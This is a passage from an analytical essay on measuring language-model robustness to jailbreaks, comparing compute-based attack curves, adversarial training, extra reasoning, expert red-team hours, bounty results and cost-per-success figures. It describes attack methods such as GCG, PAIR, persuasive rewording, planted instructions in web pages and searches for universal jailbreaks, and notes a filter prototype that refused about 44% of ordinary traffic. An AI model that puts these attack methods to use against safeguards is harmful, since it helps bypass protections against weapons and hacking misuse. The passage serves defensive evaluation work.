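Ehghaghi and colleagues also conclude that larger models gain much more protection against GCG than against templates. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, C₅₀ rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Much of this gap comes from how they count computation. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each token takes about 15 times the computation to process under either attack. The total for templates rises much less because most of it comes from the judge, whose computation stays the same. The success rates are better evidence for the conclusion, since they fell from 99% to 73% for GCG and only to 94% for templates.

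The judge also affects the vertical axis. In one published example of PAIR, the request starts as a question about illegal downloads. By the tenth step, the attacking model has turned it into a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge counts the ordinary, legal answer as a success. The judge is given only the rewritten request, so it can't detect that the attacker didn't get what he wanted. Some of PAIR's successes may therefore be worthless to an attacker.

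### What an area assumes about attackers

Any average over a curve gives some weight to each attacker budget. If f(b) is the share of attackers with budget b, the average success rate they achieve is

∫ R(b) f(b) db

Dividing the area by the width of the range gives every budget the same f, which assumes that as many attackers have 90 to 100 TFLOPs available as have 0 to 10.

Which of two models looks safer on average can depend on how attackers' budgets are distributed. Suppose one model resists every attack that uses up to 50 TFLOPs and none that uses more, while another fails on 40% of requests at any budget. If budgets are spread evenly from 0 to 100 TFLOPs, the average attack success rate is 50% against the first model and 40% against the second, so the second looks safer. But budgets may be distributed more like incomes, with as many attackers between 1 and 10 TFLOPs as between 10 and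 100. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 TFLOPs, only 15% of attackers can use more than 50. The average is then 15% against the first model and still 40% against the second, so the first looks safer.

The average also depends on where the range ends. If the tester had stopped at 60 TFLOPs, the evenly weighted average for the first model would have been 17% instead of 50%. In *Risk Under Pressure*, the range ends at a different point for every combination of model and attack, because ten steps of GCG take far more computation than ten templates and because early successes reduce the average computation used. Even if average efficiency were calculated correctly, it would therefore cover a different set of attackers for each model. A tester could avoid this by using the same range for every combination and stating the weights.

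C₅₀ needs no weights, but it depends only on where the curve crosses 50%. An attack that levels off at 49% success and one that never works both get a C₅₀ of ∞. For a model that could help with a biological weapon, a defender would want to know how much computation an attack needs to reach 1% success rather than 50%.

### When the area and the breakpoint disagree

Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, summarise a similar curve with both an area and a breakpoint. They studied software that looks for security flaws by attacking a website and checking the site's response to see whether each attack worked. Someone who controls part of the response can make the software confirm a flaw that doesn't exist. That person's budget is α, the share of the response they may write, so it measures text instead of computation.

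They tested a fixed rule that searches for certain words, and eight open language models acting as judges, on 147 responses that all of them had classified correctly without an attack. F(α) is the share of these that the attacker can turn into false confirmations. The area is the average of F over the tested range, and the breakpoint is the lowest α at which F has completed half of its own total rise. The table gives the results for the rule and four of the judges:

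| | Area | Total rise in F | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.980 | 100% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.372 | 84% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.332 | 68% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.293 | 45% | 10% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.199 | 54% | 50% |

The fixed rule does worst on both measures. Of the two judges, Gemma does better on area and Llama does better on breakpoint, by 50% to 10%. They disagree partly because the breakpoint is defined relative to each judge's maximum attack success rate. Gemma's breakpoint is where the attacker succeeds in about 22% of cases, half of the 45% maximum, while Llama's is where he succeeds in about 42%. With a fixed threshold of 50%, like the one in C₅₀, Gemma would have no breakpoint.

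A judge that rarely confirms anything can also score well on both measures. A hardened version of the rule had an area under the curve of zero, but it confirmed only 18% of the 39 findings that the original software had confirmed without an attack. The area should therefore be reported together with the share of such findings that the judge still confirms.

The curves rely on a fixed list of planted texts. When Fujiyama and Shamim searched for the shortest text that would fool each judge, the median for Llama was 20 characters, compared with about 157 at Llama's breakpoint for a response of typical length. The search covered only 12 cases and failed on three, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a breakpoint of 50% could make a defender far too confident that small insertions are harmless.

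### Attack computation against training computation

A defender can use computation too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured both the attacker's and the defender's computation in FLOPs. The study, led by the research non-profit FAR.AI, mainly used language models retrained as classifiers, for example to recognise spam. The largest model had over a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

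They found that the attacker's success rises smoothly with computation. If p is the ASR per attacked input, counting only inputs that the classifier gets right without an attack, and K is the attacker's computation, the relation is roughly

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a log₁₀ K + b

where a and b depend on the model, task and attack. A tenfold increase in K multiplies the odds of success by 10^a. With a = 1, an attack that starts at 1% would reach 9% after one tenfold increase, 50% after two and 91% after three. A test that stops at the first of these points could make a classifier look safe against an attacker with a hundred times the tester's budget.

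The defenders used adversarial training, and a small amount of it greatly reduced the attack's success rate. For one family of models on the spam task, an attack using 0.0001% of the model's original training computation succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the original computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Howe and colleagues then plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training. On logarithmic axes, the slope was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. If the slope were 0.5, for instance, a defender who used 100 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

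Larger models moved the whole curve in the defender's favour. If the trend continued, attacks would eventually require more computation than defence. That is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters, and it assumes that the attacker uses the kind of attack the defender trained against. The training used attacks that added text at the end of the input, and no model of any size reliably resisted text added at the beginning.

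In *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk about the same project, Gleave (2024) said that defence takes "orders of magnitude more compute" than attack. He added that larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable targets, so the added difficulty may not deter anyone.

A developer also performs adversarial training only once, while the attacker in this comparison must compute a new attack for each input. If a service faces a million separate attacks, the developer could use a million times as much computation as each attacker without exceeding their combined total. The developer loses this advantage if one attacker finds a text that everyone else can copy.

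### Letting the model think for longer

Developers can also use more computation when the model answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI with o1-preview and o1-mini, early models that reason at length before they answer. They measured the attack success rate for each combination of the amount of reasoning and the attacker's resources.

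They measured the attacker's resources in units that suited each attack, such as prompt tokens, queries, optimisation steps or instructions planted in a web page. The results therefore show whether the success rate rises or falls as each side uses more resources, but not how many FLOPs the defender needs to offset one FLOP used by the attacker.

On tasks with a clear right answer, more reasoning usually helped the model resist attacks. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring planted text with instructions to give a different answer. For any fixed amount of planted text, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as reasoning increased. The same happened in most tests with instructions planted in web pages.

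More reasoning by the target gave little protection against an attacking model that rephrased harmful requests. The attacker could usually find a version that the target's rules allowed but the judge still counted as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to vague rules, which extra reasoning can't fix.

They also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. The average number of attempts per success rose from 11.0 at the lowest level to 22.6 at the highest, but barely changed across the three middle levels. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the rise is uncertain. When the researchers tried the successful prompts at the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. An attacker who reuses someone else's prompt can therefore skip most of the attempts and still have a fair chance of success.

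Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to attack. At most settings, answers with unusually long reasoning were also more vulnerable than typical ones, because the model sometimes got stuck in unproductive loops. More reasoning therefore doesn't protect the model on every request, even though it helps on average.

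Two later papers narrow the result further. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that more reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but makes a model less robust if its reasoning steps are exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust.

Unlike adversarial training, extra reasoning adds compute to every request, including the harmless ones. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, doubling the reasoning on all traffic means doubling it for 9,999 harmless requests to make one attack harder. The extra reasoning may also improve the answers to harmless requests, which could justify the added compute. A developer could also reserve long reasoning for suspicious requests.

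### Is computation the right unit?

FLOP counts don't depend on the attacker's hardware, and they let a defender plot a gradient attack and a rewriting attack on the same axis. The defender can also convert FLOPs into energy, time or money by making further assumptions.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) used FLOPs before Ehghaghi and colleagues did. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* compared five attacks by total FLOPs, after adapting each to get past a filter for unnatural text. PAIR succeeded on an average of 13% of requests across ten models, while a random-search attack succeeded on 82% and was the most efficient. In *Risk Under Pressure*, PAIR succeeded on at least 75% for every model except one. The two studies used different models, instructions and judges, and counting FLOPs doesn't make results from such different studies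 comparable.

The amounts of computation in *Risk Under Pressure* are also too small to deter attackers, unlike the work factor of a good cipher, which is astronomically large. Running GCG for up to ten steps on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or about one to three minutes per request. The other attacks took 9 to 18 seconds. A tenfold difference between two models is clear on the plot but would make little difference to an attacker with a single rented processor.

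A better attack method can also reduce the computation needed to attack an unchanged model, so any measured amount is only an upper limit on what a more skilled attacker would need. *Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that invent new optimisation attacks, and tests those attacks on a safety filter from OpenAI. With a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per attack, hundreds of times what the ten-step GCG runs used, the best earlier method succeeded on 47.5% of 40 harmful requests and the best new one on 80%. The search that produced the new method ran 100 experiments of about 10¹⁵ FLOPs each. Excluding the agents' own computation, this was less than the budget for a single attack.

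A FLOP count usually leaves out the human work of inventing an attack. People wrote the eight templates in *Risk Under Pressure* before the test began, and the results include only the computation needed to use them. Someone who looks up a ready-made jailbreak uses almost no FLOPs to find it. If finding a jailbreak takes 500 TFLOPs and it then works on 1,000 requests, the search averages half a TFLOP per request. The curve counts the full search for every request, so it describes an attacker who never reuses a jailbreak.

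Computation also doesn't measure the risk of getting caught. An attacker who sends ten disguised requests to a public service uses few FLOPs but gives the provider ten chances to close his account. Someone who runs GCG privately on a small open model uses far more FLOPs but may need to send only the finished text. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, strings optimised on the smallest Qwen2.5 worked on 15% of HarmBench requests to Qwen3-8B and 6% of JailbreakBench requests. The success rate soon levelled off, so more computation of the same kind would probably not have helped. An attacker whose accounts are hard to replace may still prefer the private attack, despite the extra computation.

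Many successful attacks on recent commercial models use little computation. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that 247 of the 477 successes of one iterative attack on Claude Fable 5 came at the first step. The most effective attack on Fable 5.1, the newest model in the study, was a persuasive rewording with no iterations, which also used the least computation.

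Boreiko and colleagues warn that a defence may look robust only because attacking it takes more computation than researchers have available. An attacker with more resources or a more efficient method could still break it. An attack success curve that stays low up to the researchers' computing limit therefore doesn't show that the defence is strong.

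## Counting expert hours and attacker skill

A count of computing operations leaves out the time people spend inventing an attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, uses that time as its main measure of safeguards. Its red team, made up of experts who act as attackers, records how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI defines this as an attack that works across a range of malicious requests and gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

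Like a measured amount of computation, the recorded time is only an upper limit on what a more skilled attacker would need.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, to get past the second's. Both attacks made the model comply with harmful requests at a similarly high rate. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the second.

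In the first test, the experts found and used a public attack, while in the second they had to develop a new one. The 10 minutes therefore doesn't show how long it would take to break the first system without a public attack. Its developer might have made the first test take much longer by blocking that one attack. AISI also warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

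The times depend heavily on what the attacker wants and whose model he attacks. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, gives these approximate figures:

| What varies | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, for recent models | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Type of request, for one model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

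The difference between types of request arises because companies have concentrated their strongest filters on biological weapons. AISI even found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A developer who published only the five-hour figure would mislead customers about how the same model handles other requests.

Attacks are also easier when a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker can then run his own copy and switch off any separate filters, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. AISI's experts broke such models about as quickly as the least protected closed ones. According to a summary published with Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

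AISI also checked whether more capable models resist attacks better. It took attacks from a public competition, measured their average success rate against each model, and compared this with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, so GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies acknowledges a slight upward trend but attributes the large gains, such as the 40-fold one, to deliberate investment in safeguards. The plot shows that capability alone explains little of the variation, but it is weaker evidence for the role of investment, because it doesn't measure investment and it shows attack success rates instead of expert hours.

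### Six hours in 2026

AISI planned regular editions of its report, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, but its list of posts showed no second edition by late October 2026. More recent times come from developers and the press.

In April 2026, OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.5 that AISI had spent six hours of expert work developing a universal jailbreak for hacking requests. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but a configuration fault prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier version of the safeguards, and the card includes no such figure for the released version.

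The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also mentions a result of about six hours for OpenAI's newest chatbot, probably from the same test, and reports that AISI had found major gaps in every leading model it examined. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, in July. According to the security vendor Penligent, the model's system card states that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

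The seven-hour figure is for biology and the six-hour figure is for hacking, so the difference between them is not evidence of a decline. Many dangerous hacking requests closely resemble the daily work of security professionals. AISI suggests that a subject with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a strict filter would block few legitimate users.

### Two tests of two different systems

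Anthropic has published a different kind of hour count, from bounty programmes with many participants. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two filters, one for the user's input and one for the model's answer as it appears. A language model writes the training examples for both, following a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden content.

The first test offered rewards of up to $15,000 for breaking a prototype. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 took an active part. Each looked for a single method that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and none of the methods in their 113 reports got answers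 to all ten questions.

That outcome depends on the threshold. Nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions, which many people would call a universal jailbreak. But the highest-scoring reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading, so some of those answers were probably less useful than their scores suggest. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. The results also depended on the choice of questions, since over 30 reports answered the easiest one and only four answered the hardest.

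The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues therefore built an improved version, with a different constitution that covered only chemical weapons, and tested it automatically.

| | Prototype | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Bounty, about 4,720 hours | Automated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Success per attempt fell from 86% to under 5% |
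| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters |

A defender who saw only the bounty result might install a filter that refuses nearly half of customers' requests. The fall from 86% to under 5% doesn't show how the filter performs against people who adapt to it. The 0.38-point increase in refusals, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, doesn't measure security, because a filter that blocked nothing would have a lower figure.

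Combining the three results can also mislead, because they describe two different systems. The version that withstood thousands of hours of attacks refused 44% of traffic, and the paper reports no bounty for the version with few refusals.

The 86% also depends on the researchers' decision to keep only attempts that worked on a model with no safety training. When they took a random sample of prompts from the bounty, the success rate was 14% on a model with ordinary safety training and no filters, and 0.5% with the prototype's filters. In many of these prompts, participants had changed the meaning of the question to get past the filters, so even a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer only 16% of the time. Anyone who didn't know this would take the 14% as a sign that the model was well protected without filters.

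### One serious flaw in 1,736 hours

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four later versions, again with bounties. Participants had eight questions, and a method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The main measure is the number of such vulnerabilities per query.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Production traffic refused |
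|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, and no method got answers to all eight questions. On a service with a million exchanges a day, this version would refuse about 500, compared with 3,800 at the earlier rate of 0.38%. Some of those 500 may be real attempts at misuse, so the rate of wrong refusals could be below 0.05%.

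Refusals clearly improved, but the improvement in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of turning up one or none.

Anthropic also changed the rules before testing the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their grading criteria. These changes probably affected how many flaws participants found. Anthropic also stopped charging queries against participants' credits. If people sent more careless queries as a result, the number of flaws found per query would fall even if the filter hadn't changed.

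A single count of hours can also mislead. The participant who found the final version's one vulnerability reported spending 30 hours on it, while the whole programme took 1,736 hours. An attacker as good as that participant might need 30 hours, but quoting only that figure ignores the participants who failed, and most never found a high-risk vulnerability. Quoting only the total hides how quickly the right person can succeed.

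The 183 participants in the first bounty spent 4,720 hours in total, an average of about 26 hours each. This total is not evidence that one skilled person could work full-time for two years without success, because most of the participants probably spent much of their time on the same early ideas.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that the final version had the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This comparison favours systems with few findings, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be much quicker than a single discovery, even when the testers work at the same pace.

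The results depend heavily on who takes part, as a footnote to the paper shows. No bounty participant found a method that got the third system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Skill as a gap between attacker and target

An hour of an expert's work is a different budget from an hour of a novice's. Evaluators of spoof detectors account for this with formal attacker levels, but a finer measure would need many attackers of known ability working under the same conditions. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) met this need by using language models as the attackers.

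The researchers removed the safety training from 22 models so that they would cooperate as attackers, then tested them against 29 target models in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker used up to four published methods, such as PAIR, which rewrites a request after each failure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 50 harmful requests on which at least one of up to 25 attempts succeeded. The result for each pair is the ASR of its most successful method.

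Panfilov and colleagues measure capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so that going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. For each target they then fitted a straight line:

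logit(ASR) = kδ + b

The slope k determines how quickly success falls as the target pulls ahead. The constant b is lower for targets with better safeguards. Converted back into percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve. The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which give these predictions for an attacker that scores 60%:

| Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
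| 40% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 60% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 90% | −1.79 | 2% |

A deployed model can become easier to attack even if it doesn't change. If a new open model raises the attacker's score from 60% to 80%, the predicted attack success rate against a target that scores 60% rises from 31% to 71%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

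The curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to one family of open models, Qwen2.5, also closely matched the results for leading closed models left out of the fit. But the median line can be badly wrong for a particular target. At gaps below −3.5, it predicts an ASR of about 0.1%, whereas the researchers report only that the measured rates stayed at or below 20%. Four early Llama models were also much more robust than their scores implied, probably because of unusually heavy safety training. The researchers excluded those four when they calculated an R² of 0.83 for the relation between a target's capability and the highest ASR against it.

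That 0.83 seems to contradict AISI's 0.097. The attackers may account for some of the difference. Panfilov and colleagues' best attacker scored about 62%, below many of the targets, and this is the range where extra capability helps a target most. AISI used attacks that people devised in a competition and organisers then selected. If those attacks were strong enough to work on most models, a target's capability would matter less than its safeguards. The studies also used different models and capability tests, so this explanation is a guess.

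Skill at attacking also differs from general knowledge. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with their scores on the science and engineering parts, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasion is involved. Attackers also need to recognise a good answer. When the researchers gave a fixed attacker a better judge to rank its attempts, the success rate of the top-ranked attempt rose, but the rate over all 25 attempts stayed nearly the same. Someone who can use every answer needs less judgement than someone who must pick one, although a novice with 25 contradictory answers about chemistry may be no better off.

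Panfilov and colleagues use the median line to forecast how often human attackers would succeed. They assume that a person would score 89.8%. The formula then gives an attack success rate of 30% against a target that scores 90% and 11% against one that scores 95%, so people would gradually lose their ability to break the best models.

So far, AISI's evidence doesn't fit this well. By late 2025 the leading models already beat PhD-level experts on its biology questions, and in 2026 it was still finding universal jailbreaks in every system. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers differ from the simulated ones. People carry what they learn from one request to the next and have tactics beyond the four methods in the study. They also use AI tools, so their capability isn't fixed at 89.8% or any other level.

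### How much can one search time show?

Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says that AISI is working on better ones. One reason is the small number of searches. AISI's report gives one time for each system, without a spread. Suppose that each time comes from a single search and that the experts have the same chance of success in every hour. For two equally strong systems, the probability that one search takes at least r times as long as the other is

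2 / (1 + r)

If two systems were equally hard to break, the probability of seeing at least a 42-fold difference (10 minutes against seven hours) would be about 5%, so the second system probably was harder to break. But the true ratio of average search times could be anything from barely above 1 to about 1,600, with 95% confidence. For a tenfold difference (30 minutes against five hours), the probability is 18%, so the difference AISI found between providers could easily be due to luck.

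This calculation may be too pessimistic. Experts who work through a familiar list of ideas in a fixed order will have more consistent times than the formula assumes, and the 10-minute test involved hardly any searching. Repeating each test with a few separate teams would still be more informative than timing one team to the nearest minute.

AISI's testers also had help that ordinary attackers lack. In 2025, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and its internal policy guidance on biology, and let them see its safety monitors' reasoning. It also switched off some protections so that the testers could examine others separately. Anthropic let government testers see its classifiers' scores. With such access, experts can find flaws faster than an equally skilled outsider, who also risks losing his account with every blocked request. The published hours therefore probably understate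 how long such an outsider would need, though it is unclear by how much.

Testers improve with practice, which distorts comparisons over time. Anthropic reports that repeated testing lets outside teams learn a system deeply and find more complex flaws in it. A team that needed seven hours to break one system might need only four for an equally strong successor. Steady times could mean that defences have stopped improving, or that defenders and testers are improving at the same pace. Davies believes that both sides have advanced. Retesting an old system alongside each new one would help separate changes in the testers' skill from changes in the defences, as long as nobody had published an attack on the old system in the meantime.

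### When somebody else has done the work

Publishing a jailbreak can cut the time needed to break a system from hours to minutes, even though the system stays the same. Suppose an expert spends seven hours developing a new jailbreak and shares it with 99 other people, and each of the 100 then needs 10 minutes to apply it. Together they spend just under 24 hours, or about 14 minutes each, but the 99 who received the jailbreak spend only 10 minutes each.

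A measured time is therefore most useful alongside the time the developer needs to notice and block an attack. OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, as it reports for GPT-6 Astra. These checks prevent the quickest kind of success, the one in AISI's 10-minute test, but they cover only attacks the developer knows about.

A draft scale that Anthropic published in 2026 for rating jailbreaks in hacking keeps finding an attack separate from using it. It scores each jailbreak on four points:

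- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has
- how many different tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill he needs to turn it into a working attack, once he knows the technique
- how easily he can obtain the technique

A public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder has kept confidential, gets zero. The scale also separates expertise in hacking from expertise in language models, whereas a count of "expert hours" combines them. Anthropic adds the four scores to reach a severity level from 0 to 4, so two very different jailbreaks can get the same level, as with the points totals for spoof attacks. The four separate scores are more informative, and any of them may change after the test. For example, if a confidential jailbreak leaks, its discoverability score rises from zero to the maximum.

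### Expert hours and machine hours

Counting expert hours made the most sense when people searched for jailbreaks themselves. In the session that The New York Times observed at AISI, four experts tried to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot by asking in various ways. When it refused, they used a custom program to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The automated attack system that beat Anthropic's bounty entrants later that year ran for one to two days on each target.

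If an expert spends 20 minutes starting a program that searches for attacks and it runs overnight, the attack took 20 minutes of expert time, 12 hours of elapsed time and some amount of computing. A tester who reports only expert time would record a sharp drop in security when his team adopts the program, even if the safeguards are as strong as before. Whether the defender is actually less secure depends on who else has the program. An attacker without it still has to search by hand, at least until somebody releases a copy.

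Machine hours can't replace expert hours one for one either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on one processor. Yet according to Penligent, AISI's team found some of its jailbreaks for the same model in only hours. An hour of processor time evidently achieves far less than an hour of an expert's time, and the ratio will shift as the search programs improve. A tester can report both totals, but adding them requires a common unit, such as money.

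## Estimating the price of a working jailbreak

Money is a natural common unit for an attacker's expenses, which may include access to a model, processor time and an expert's pay. The simplest price is the cost per success:

cost per success = b / ASR

Here b is the average amount the attacker spends on each harmful request, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of those requests on which the attacker succeeds. An attacker who spends $2 on each of 100 requests and succeeds on ten of them has paid $200 for ten successes, or $20 each.

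Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used this measure to test a defence against jailbreaks spread over several turns of a conversation. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to assess where a conversation is heading before each reply. They then counted the turns, attempts or rounds of revision per success, depending on the attack, and divided the figure for the defended model by the figure for the original one. The result, which they call the Defense Robustness Index, is the factor by which the defence multiplies the attacker's effort.

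Across seven attacks on 120 harmful requests, the index ranged from 3.1 to 121.9. The highest value comes from an attack that succeeded on 104 requests without the defence and on two with it. The attacker had up to six attempts per request and used all six on the 118 that failed, so the attack averaged about 360 attempts per success, compared with about three without the defence. This value is very uncertain because it is based on only two successes. A third success would have lowered it to about 80, and with no successes it would have been infinite.

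The index also doesn't measure how a model responds to harmless requests. The defended model still answered 93% of requests that sound sensitive but are harmless, about the same as the original. An experimental version trained with a simpler reward had a cost per success at least 25 times higher on one of the attacks, but it refused 37% of the requests in one of the two harmless sets.

The limit on attempts per request can also change the average number of attempts per success. If every attempt at every request has the same chance p of success, and the attacker stops at the first success, the average is 1/p under any limit. But suppose half the requests succeed on the first attempt and the rest never do. The average is then two if the attacker may try each request once, and 11 if he may try it up to ten times. The defence looks stronger against the second attacker only because he makes more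 attempts at requests that never succeed.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report for the non-profit FAR.AI, raises a different objection to averages. A real attacker may need only one working jailbreak, and an average doesn't show whether the successes are different attacks or small variations on a single attack. The report gives a plain average, but also estimates what an attacker would spend to find a first reusable jailbreak.

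### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI ran its tests in two rounds, in the weeks of June 29 and July 13, 2026. The main comparison covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The harmful requests fall into five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one domain. This definition is less demanding than AISI's because FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct.

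Each candidate attack combines some of 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

Trying all 1,500 candidates on all 360 requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts. They used three stages instead, and decided separately for each model and domain whether a candidate went on to the next:

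1. The candidate faces 8 requests and must succeed on at least 4.
2. It faces 24 new requests and must succeed on at least 12.
3. It faces all 72 requests and counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 54.

The first stage takes 240,000 attempts and rejects few good candidates. An attack that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing it, while one that works 30% of the time has a 19% chance.

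| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Average cost of each | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | $58 | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | $278 | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | None found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | None found | 0 |

The average cost per universal jailbreak is the total spent on the random search divided by the number found. FAR.AI therefore spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok and $5,000 on the search against Gemini.

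FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain, but the report doesn't support this. A jailbreak counts if it is universal in just one domain. Most of the jailbreaks from the random search were universal in only one, and none was universal in biology against Grok 4.5.

### How judge errors affect the 75% threshold

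GPT-5.4 mini scored each response on how far it complied, how relevant it was to the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response counted as a success only if all three scores were high enough. Members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand to check the model's judgements. The model had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

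Before a second review, these rates were 2.9% and 28.5%. The reviewers did not see the judge's verdicts, but they relabelled only the responses on which the judge and the first person had disagreed. This review could remove disagreements but not add any, so the final rates probably make the judge look slightly more accurate than it is.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that the test may have produced more jailbreaks than they counted. The effect could be large near the threshold. If the judge makes errors at the same rate for every attack, the true success rate of an attack that scores 75% is

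(0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) = 98%

The threshold is far stricter than it looks because the judge can miss real successes. In biology, it missed 20 of the 60 real successes and accepted none of the failures. At that rate, an attack that worked every time would score 67% on average and usually fail the test.

The judge probably misses fewer successes when an attack is strong and the answers are clear, since ten expert-chosen attacks passed in biology against Grok 4.3, the previous version. But the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini, which may be partly because the judge missed some successes.

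The share of successes the judge would miss on Claude or GPT models is unknown, because the 200 sampled responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no real successes. Timm and colleagues argue that error rates are similar enough across models for the comparison to hold, but their evidence on missed successes comes only from Grok and Gemini. Their ranking is probably still right, because missing a quarter of successes would be very unlikely to reduce a count of hundreds of universal jailbreaks to zero.

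### The dollar formula

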